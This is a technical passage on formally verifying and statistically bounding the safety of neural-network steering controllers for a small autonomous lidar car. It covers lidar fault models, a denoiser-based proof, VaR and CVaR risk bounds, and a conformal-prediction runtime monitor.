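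The geometry supports this explanation. On a straight, a half-degree heading error changes the two readings at 11.5 degrees to either side of straight ahead by about 16 centimeters each. The next pair changes by 4 centimeters, and the rest by less. So 19 of the 21 rays, just over 90 percent, would stay within the 5-centimeter mark.

The group does not say how it decided which rays were reflected for this check. If it excluded rays because their readings were much too long, it may have removed other large errors too. The car was also standing still, so the check could not detect errors caused by motion, such as those that occur when a lidar measures its rays one after another while the car turns.

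The proof assumes exact lidar readings, so it does not cover even 5-centimeter errors. In the earlier half-centimeter slice, for example, the readings 11.5 degrees to the left and right always have the same sum. Errors of a few centimeters can change that sum, and Verisig did not compute the network's output for such scans.

In practice, small errors were probably not the main danger. The group had trained the networks with measurement noise. All six controllers in *Risk Verification* kept the required distance in at least 90 percent of simulated runs with random noise on every ray, with 3.7 to 9.1 centimeters to spare. When five rays were also missing throughout, none met that standard. Training with noise does little to prepare a network for a reading that is wrong by several meters.

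### The remaining assumptions

| Assumption | Separate test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Every ray returns the distance to the nearest wall | Covering reflective surfaces | Failed |
| Readings are otherwise exact | Scans from a parked car | False, mostly by less than 5 cm |
| The starting heading is exact | None | Almost certainly false, effect unknown |
| The hallway has exactly the modeled dimensions | Indirect, from the same scans | Held to within about 10 cm |
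| The slip angle is zero | Comparison of predictions, without published figures | Held, according to the group |
| The throttle is constant and the fitted speed is right | None | Never isolated |
| The lidar and steering act ten times a second without delay | None | Never isolated |

At this speed, errors in the untested assumptions can account for few crashes on their own. Any delay, skidding or error in speed was presumably also present in the modified hallway, where the car still completed 109 of 120 runs. These errors may still have contributed to crashes in the unmodified hallway, because a car that is already turning late has less room to recover from a bad scan.

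The proof allows only one starting heading, but the parked-car check suggests that the group could not measure the car's heading precisely, let alone set it exactly for every run. An uncorrected error of half a degree would take the car 8 centimeters off its line over 9 meters. The networks had practice correcting such errors because the group randomized the starting conditions in training, but the group did not test how different headings affected the real car.

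**Hallway dimensions.** The parked-car scans support, to within centimeters, the group's statement that the real hallway had the modeled dimensions. If the hallway had been more than 10 centimeters too wide or too narrow, most of the rays on at least one side would have been off by more than 5 centimeters. The scans are evidence only for the places where the group took them. Recessed doors farther along would also break the assumption, and the group does not say whether there were any.

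**Slip angle.** The group found that the slip angle hardly matters but gives no figures. The effect of leaving it out is not always negligible. If the car steers at 15 degrees through a whole 90-degree turn and nothing corrects its path, the final positions predicted with and without the slip angle are about 32 centimeters apart.

The simplified equations are exact for the middle of the rear axle, 22.5 centimeters behind the center of mass, as long as the tires do not skid. The model uses a single point for both the car's position and the lidar's, so the error amounts to putting the lidar in the wrong place. The platform's own simulator avoids this problem because it has a separate setting for the distance from the lidar to the rear axle, listed in F1TENTH's *Advanced Information*.

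The group did not report a test for skidding. At top speed and full steering lock, the tires have to provide a sideways acceleration of 3.4 meters per second squared, about a third of gravity. Rubber on a clean, dry floor can normally do this, but dust or polish could reduce the grip.

**Throttle and speed.** The controller could not change the throttle, so that part of the assumption held by design. The car's actual speed may still have varied with the battery or the floor. A car 10 percent faster than the model travels 26 centimeters between scans instead of 24. The published recordings could help check the speed. When the car is driving straight at top speed and the front wall is in range, the reading straight ahead should fall by 24 centimeters per scan.

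The model leaves out the time the real car's computer needs to process a scan and its motor needs to turn the wheels. F1TENTH's simulator has a setting for how fast the steering can move, but the Penn model does not. A total delay of a tenth of a second would start the turn 24 centimeters late. On the simple path from the middle of one hallway to the middle of the next, the car would then come out 51 centimeters from the front wall instead of 75. That is still a safe distance, but the delay would use up more than half of the 45-centimeter safety margin.

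### How the motion equations could be checked

Ivanov and colleagues note that model validation techniques could bound the worst-case error of the motion model. Some of them later developed a tool, described in *ModelGuard* (Carpenter, Ivanov and colleagues, 2021), that checks whether any allowed setting of a model's unknown parameters could have produced a recorded run, to within a chosen error.

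Suppose a model assumes that a car travels at some constant speed between 2.0 and 2.8 meters per second, and a recording shows that it traveled 3.5 meters in two seconds, with an allowed error of 0.1 meters. The tool might try a speed of 2.4, which predicts 4.8 meters. That is 1.3 meters off, or 1.2 more than allowed. Changing the speed by 1 meter per second changes the prediction by 2 meters, so every speed within 0.6 of 2.4 must also be wrong. This covers the whole range the model allows, so the recording contradicts the model.

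A realistic model has several parameters, so the tool tries many random settings. If one fits, the recording is certainly consistent with the model. If none does, the tool estimates how much of the parameter range it has ruled out. The method requires a limit on how fast the model's output can change with its parameters. The car's motion equations have such a limit over a bounded range, but the lidar formula does not, because its output jumps at the inside corner. The Penn recordings contain only lidar scans, so testing the motion equations separately would require new runs with an independent system tracking the car's position.

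## Can lidar faults be included in the proof?

A proof can cover faulty scans only if the lidar model can produce them. The most cautious way to extend the Penn model is to let each ray in every scan return either the correct distance or 5 meters. This rule covers every pattern of missing rays that a real hallway could cause, without requiring anyone to know where the shiny surfaces are, but it makes a proof impossible.

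### Why the worst case allows no proof

If the proof must allow any ray to go missing at any time, it must also allow all 21 to be missing for the whole run. Every reading would then be 5 meters, wherever the car is. The controllers have no memory, so they would output the same steering angle at every scan, and the car would drive in a straight line or a circle. Neither path goes down several meters of hallway and then around a corner. The safety property is therefore false for every network of this type, and no better tool or extra computing time could prove it.

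A usable rule has to limit the faults. If at most five of the 21 rays can be missing at once, there are 27,896 possible patterns, counting the one with no missing rays. The pattern can change from scan to scan, so two scans allow 778 million combinations. Verisig could avoid this branching by storing a single range for each reading, for example from 0.75 to 5 meters for a ray pointing straight at a side wall. But with ranges that wide, the computed steering angle could be almost anything. At top speed, a car that may steer anywhere between its limits can reach the forbidden strip along the wall from the middle of the hallway in about half a second, so the proof would fail after five or six scans.

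Even with unlimited computing, a sound tool could not prove that the four networks tested in the 2020 simulation are safe when five lidar rays are missing near the turn, because the networks crashed in 17 to 76 percent of those runs.

Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, face the same trade-off with a taxiing aircraft and a rover. They assume that the error in a vehicle's estimate of its own state always takes the worst value within fixed bounds. They note that one can always choose bounds wide enough to contain every error that occurs, but that this makes the analysis more conservative. The added conservatism may be acceptable for errors of a few centimeters, but a missing ray can make a reading wrong by more than 4 meters.

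### The attempt to train a robust controller

Another option is to train a network that withstands the faults and then verify it. Ivanov and colleagues report in the preprint that they could not train such a controller with the best reinforcement learning algorithms of the time, even though they had found fault patterns that reproduced the crashes in simulation. They left both the training and the verification as an open problem. In the abstract of the published version, they suggest using the patterns to develop more robust learning algorithms.

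Part of the difficulty may be that a single scan can be ambiguous. When a car in the middle of the hallway nears the corner, the first change in its scan is that the reading 11.5 degrees to the right jumps to 5 meters. Losing the same ray on a straight stretch produces an identical scan.

In most positions, though, the remaining rays should contain enough information. The car's position and heading are only three numbers, so 16 correct readings usually determine them, provided the network can identify which readings are correct. The failure in 2020 may therefore be due to the training algorithms, the small networks or their lack of memory, and it doesn't show that a robust controller is impossible.

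### Learning where rays go missing

The worst-case rule allows every fault in every place, but a metal panel deflects rays only from certain positions and angles. Waite and colleagues therefore built a much narrower model. They trained a classifier that takes the car's position, its heading and the ideal scan, and predicts which of the 21 rays go missing. The model replaces those readings with 5 meters and keeps the ideal values for the rest.

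The researchers chose a classifier because a neural network's output changes continuously with its input. A network that generated the readings directly could not jump from 1.3 to 5 meters when a ray went missing. It would have to pass through all the values in between, producing scans that the real lidar never does, and Verisig would have to prove the car safe for those scans too. For noise that changes gradually, such as blur in a camera image, the researchers did use networks that generate the whole measurement.

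The training data came from 115 recorded runs of the real car. The group counted a ray as missing if its reading differed from the ideal one by more than a threshold. They set the threshold so that the model's scans matched the recorded ones as closely as possible. Missing rays were rarer, so mistakes on them counted four times as much in training.

The smallest of the group's five classifiers, with three layers of 100 neurons, labeled all 21 rays correctly in 61 percent of the recorded scans. The largest, with six layers of 200, did so in every scan. The group tested the classifiers on the same scans it had trained them on, because it considered its data too limited to set any aside for testing. The largest network may therefore have memorized the recordings, including the errors in the estimated positions.

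For the proof, the group used a classifier with five layers of 100 neurons, which labeled every ray correctly in 87 percent of the scans. Even one mislabeled ray can matter a lot. When the group gave a controller modeled and recorded versions of the same scans, the steering angles differed little on average, but sometimes by the full 30 degrees between hard left and hard right.

### A proof with faults and a denoiser

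The group left the controller as it was and put a second network, a *denoiser*, in front of it. The denoiser has one hidden layer of 100 neurons and tries to turn a faulty scan back into the ideal one. In the extended model, each control step has four parts:

1. The original lidar formula gives the ideal scan for the car's position and heading.
2. The classifier decides which rays go missing.
3. The denoiser estimates the ideal scan from what is left.
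4. The controller steers according to this estimate.

If the car moves to another hallway of the same shape, only the classifier and the denoiser need retraining.

Waite and colleagues verified the second TD3 controller with 64 neurons per layer, which already had a complete proof for the ideal lidar. The starting band was again 20 centimeters wide. The table compares the two proofs. Its totals and shares were calculated from the published averages.

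| | Ideal lidar (2020) | Learned faults and denoiser (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of the starting band | 40 | 8,236 |
| Width of most pieces | 5 mm | 0.025 mm |
| Average paths per piece | 2.75 | 6.88 |
| Average time per piece | 8,094 s | 10,733 s |
| Networks' share of the time | 11% | 42% |
| Total computing time | 90 h | about 24,600 h |

The new proof took 2.8 years of computing time, roughly 270 times as much as the old one, though on different machines. It was feasible because the classifier makes the faults depend on the car's state. Within a slice 0.025 millimeters wide, the car's possible positions at each scan are so close together that the classifier usually gives a single answer for each ray. Verisig has to follow both cases only when the answer is uncertain. In the hardest parts of the band, the group narrowed the slices to 0.001 millimeters.

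The property also differs from the 2020 one. The car must not crash, and at the end of the seven seconds it must be at least a meter past the inside corner. Waite and colleagues chose this point because the real recordings end roughly there and the fault model is unreliable beyond it. A modeled car that starts from rest and drives along the middle of both hallways reaches that point after about 4.5 seconds, so there is little data to support the fault model for the last third of the run.

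The denoiser seems to help considerably within the model. When the group simulated the same controller and faults without the denoiser, 92 percent of runs were safe. With the denoiser, the proof rules out a crash from anywhere in the band.

This guarantee holds for the real hallway only if the same rays go missing every time the car is at a given position and angle, and the classifier predicts them exactly. In 13 percent of the recorded scans, the classifier gets at least one ray wrong. At this rate, a run of 70 scans would contain about nine such scans, and the proof no longer strictly applies after the first. The car may well remain safe, since a good denoiser should tolerate a few unexpected faults, but Verisig did not check those cases. Waite and colleagues propose computing a statistical bound on the remaining error and including it in a later proof.

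### Measuring risk over many runs

If faults are partly random, one can ask how often the car gets too close to a wall, and by how much. This is the approach of *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*. For each simulated run, it records the cost

*Z* = required distance − smallest distance to a wall during the run.

A cost of −4 centimeters means the car had 4 centimeters to spare at its closest point, and a cost of 10 centimeters means it came 10 centimeters too close.

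Two numbers summarize the costs of many runs. The *value-at-risk* (VaR) at level 0.9 is the smallest number that the costs of at least 90 percent of runs do not exceed. The *conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR) is, roughly, the average cost of the worst 10 percent. Suppose that in 100 runs, the ninetieth-best has 4 centimeters to spare and the ten worst come 20 centimeters too close on average. The VaR is then −4 centimeters, which looks safe, but the CVaR is 20 centimeters.

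A finite number of runs gives only an estimate, so the method adds a correction. With *N* independent runs and a probability *p* of being wrong, the true VaR at level 0.9 is at most the value that one reads off the sample at level 0.9 + *c*, where

*c* = √( ln(π²*N*² / 3*p*) / 2*N* ).

For 50,000 runs and *p* = 0.05, *c* is 0.016, so the bound is the cost that 91.6 percent of the simulated runs do not exceed. The method works for any network and any number of lidar rays because the formula does not depend on how the costs came about.

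This method needs at least about 890 runs, because with fewer, 0.9 + *c* is greater than 1 and there is no bound. The Penn group had only ten real runs per controller in the unmodified hallway, too few to bound the physical car's risk. The runs therefore have to come from a simulator, and the reliability of the result depends on how accurately the simulator models the lidar.

### How much the lidar model changes the risk

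The study uses simulations with noise only, simulations with five rays missing throughout, and a lidar model learned from the real recordings. This model is a generative network that takes the car's position and heading and produces random scans resembling those recorded there. Unlike Waite and colleagues' classifier, it can produce different faults in the same place.

The table shows the bounds for the six controllers in centimeters, at 95 percent confidence. Negative numbers are safe.

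| Controller | VaR, noise only | VaR, five rays missing | VaR, learned lidar | CVaR, learned lidar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DDPG, 64 neurons) | −9.1 | 11.1 | 12.2 | 16.7 |
| 2 (TD3, 64 neurons) | −5.9 | 8.4 | 8.5 | 12.1 |
| 3 (DDPG, 128 neurons) | −3.7 | 16.5 | 11.9 | 18.4 |
| 4 (DDPG, 64 neurons) | −9.1 | 2.6 | 10.6 | 15.2 |
| 5 (TD3, 128 neurons) | −6.7 | 4.1 | 8.0 | 10.6 |
| 6 (TD3, 64 neurons) | −5.0 | 3.0 | 5.5 | 10.3 |

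With the learned lidar, all three TD3 controllers have lower risk than all three DDPG controllers on both measures. The 2020 runs in the unmodified hallway showed the same pattern with different networks, which is some evidence that the learned model captures what matters about the real faults. But with noise alone, the two safest controllers are ones trained with DDPG.

Controller 4's ranking depends on the risk measure. With five rays missing, it has the lowest VaR of the six, but its CVaR is 10.6 centimeters, higher than that of controllers 5 and 6. It usually copes with the missing rays, but does badly when it fails. With the learned lidar, its VaR rises to 10.6 centimeters and it falls to fourth place.

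### Carrying a risk bound to another system

The study also proves a theorem about moving from one system to another. Suppose the car drives twice from the same start, once with each lidar, and the two paths are never more than Δ apart. The second car can then come at most Δ closer to a wall than the first, so

risk on the second system ≤ risk on the first system + Δ.

Δ is too large for this to be very useful. To measure it, Ivanov and his co-authors ran 5,000 pairs of simulations for each controller. One simulation in each pair had five missing rays, and the other used the learned lidar. The largest separation between the two cars was between 2.6 and 2.9 meters, depending on the controller, because the cars quickly drift apart once one of them turns late or hits a wall.

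For controller 6, the theorem bounds the VaR at 2.84 meters (3 centimeters plus 2.81 meters), while direct simulation gives 5.5 centimeters. The bound is uninformative because no car in a hallway 1.5 meters wide can break a distance rule by more than 75 centimeters.

A second version of the theorem replaces the largest separation with the risk of the separation. It requires a risk measure for which the risk of a sum never exceeds the sum of the risks. CVaR always has this property but VaR does not, so the study's VaR figures for this version are not strictly guaranteed. The CVaR bounds range from 1.6 to 2.5 meters, which is still too large for the hallway.

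The theorem also guarantees that the safer of two controllers stays safer, but only if their risks differ by at least 2Δ, which is more than 5 meters here. With five rays missing, the largest difference in VaR between any two controllers was only 14 centimeters.

Measuring the separation also requires paired runs on both systems, and anyone who can collect enough runs on the second system can estimate its risk directly. With a physical car, it isn't even possible to repeat a run with the same random disturbances. The theorem is more useful for explaining why similar systems have similar risks than for certifying the real car.

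### An alarm while the car drives

The methods described so far assess a controller before it drives. Lin and colleagues instead monitor the simulated car while it drives with missing or noisy lidar rays, and try to predict when it is about to come within 30 centimeters of a wall. The car uses one of the 2020 DDPG controllers with 64 neurons per layer.

The monitor uses the car's states rather than the lidar scan. At each step, a small network takes the last five states and predicts the next five, which cover half a second. The monitor calculates the smallest margin above the 30-centimeter limit across these predictions, subtracts an allowance *C* for prediction errors, and raises an alarm if the result is negative.

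The allowance *C* comes from *adaptive conformal prediction*, a statistical method that adjusts to recent prediction errors. Half a second after each prediction, the monitor can compare the predicted margin with the true one and record any overestimate. If 90 percent of past overestimates were at most 8 centimeters, *C* is 8 centimeters, and a predicted margin of 12 centimeters triggers no alarm. If missing rays then make the car behave in ways that are new to the predictor, the overestimates grow, and once *C* passes 12 centimeters, the same prediction triggers an alarm.

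The method also adjusts the percentage. Let *m* be the share of overestimates that may exceed *C*, which starts at 0.1. After each step,

new *m* = old *m* + 0.005 × (0.1 − *e*),

where *e* is 1 if the latest overestimate exceeded *C* and 0 if it did not. Each such miss lowers *m* by 0.0045 and makes the monitor more cautious, while each success raises it by 0.0005. Nine successes therefore cancel one miss, which pushes the long-run miss rate toward 10 percent whatever kind of fault occurs.

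This is a guarantee about averages over time. After *T* steps, the average probability that the true margin is at least the predicted one minus *C* is no less than

0.9 − 0.105 / (0.005*T*).

For a seven-second run of 70 steps, that comes to only 60 percent. It reaches 89 percent after 2,100 steps, or three and a half minutes. The misses may also cluster where they do the most harm. In the group's simulations, performance dropped suddenly in places such as sharp corners.

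Standard conformal prediction guarantees more, but only if new data resemble the calibration data. With a coverage target of 90 percent, it achieved 88 percent with five missing rays and 72 percent with the strongest noise. A variant that tolerates limited change in the data did not apply either, because even the ordinary runs differed too much from the calibration data.

### How well the alarm works

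Adaptive conformal prediction compensates for a poor predictor by raising more alarms, so Lin and colleagues also retrain the predictor. They collect the stretches of driving with large prediction errors, group similar ones and train an additional network for each group. The monitor then switches between the networks as the car drives, so the additional training doesn't worsen its predictions of ordinary driving.

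The simulations included 200 runs for each of four faults: three missing rays, five missing rays, random errors of up to 0.9 meters in the readings, and random errors of up to 1.0 meters. The table gives the results for ordinary driving and for the more severe fault of each kind.

| Condition | Monitor | Violations caught | Alarms that were right | Average warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added faults | Prediction alone | 40% | 93% | 2.8 steps |
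| No added faults | With allowance | 90% | 56% | 4.5 steps |
| Five missing rays | Prediction alone | 48% | 100% | 2.9 steps |
| Five missing rays | With allowance | 56% | 92% | 3.1 steps |
| Five missing rays | With allowance and retraining | 94% | 76% | 4.8 steps |
| Errors up to 1.0 m | Prediction alone | 79% | 97% | 4.0 steps |
| Errors up to 1.0 m | With allowance | 96% | 61% | 4.8 steps |
| Errors up to 1.0 m | With allowance and retraining | 98% | 79% | 4.9 steps |

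With five missing rays, most of the improvement comes from retraining. But retraining requires data from earlier drives with the same fault, including the crashes. A car that encounters reflective surfaces for the first time would therefore have only the second-best monitor, which misses almost half the violations.

An alarm also has to leave the car time to react. At top speed, the car travels about 1.15 meters in 4.8 steps. According to the fitted speed equation, it rolls almost 1.5 meters after the throttle drops to 4, the setting at which it eventually stops. The alarm would therefore have to trigger real braking or hand over to a better controller, and the study includes neither.

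The most demanding assumption is that the monitor has the car's exact state, along with an exact map. Lin and colleagues assume this to keep monitoring separate from estimating where the car is. In the real hallway, that estimate would probably have to come from the lidar with the missing rays. If the car's exact position and heading were available, the car would hardly need the faulty scan, because it could calculate the correct one with the original lidar formula.

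### What one still has to assume about the faults

| Approach | Assumption about the faults | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case proof | They stay within a fixed limit | No violation, if a proof succeeds |
| Learned fault model | The car's position and heading determine them, as the classifier predicts | No crash from anywhere in the starting band |
| Risk bound | They are as frequent and as varied as in the simulator | With 95% confidence, at least 90% of runs stay within the stated cost |
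| Runtime monitor | None, but the car's state and the map must be exact | In the long run, about 90% of margins are no worse than predicted |

A stronger guarantee generally needs a more specific assumption, and the specific assumptions here apply to only one place. Both the classifier and the generative lidar model learned from recordings of a single hallway. If someone moves a metal cabinet, the 2023 proof covers only the old arrangement. To cover the new one, the group would have to record new runs, retrain two networks and repeat almost three years' worth of computing. The monitor would adapt by itself, but it offers much less protection during a seven-second run.

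One could test the learned fault model further without driving the car again, by training the classifier on the runs of ten controllers and checking how well it predicts faults along the unfamiliar paths of the other two. Waite and colleagues plan an exhaustive check of this general kind.

None of the three later studies tested its method on the physical car. The denoiser would be the easiest to try because it works with an existing controller. The verified controller would be a poor choice for a short experiment because it completed nine of its ten runs in the unmodified hallway without a denoiser, which leaves little room for improvement. The first DDPG controller with 64 neurons per layer crashed in all ten, so even a few safe runs with a denoiser would be informative.
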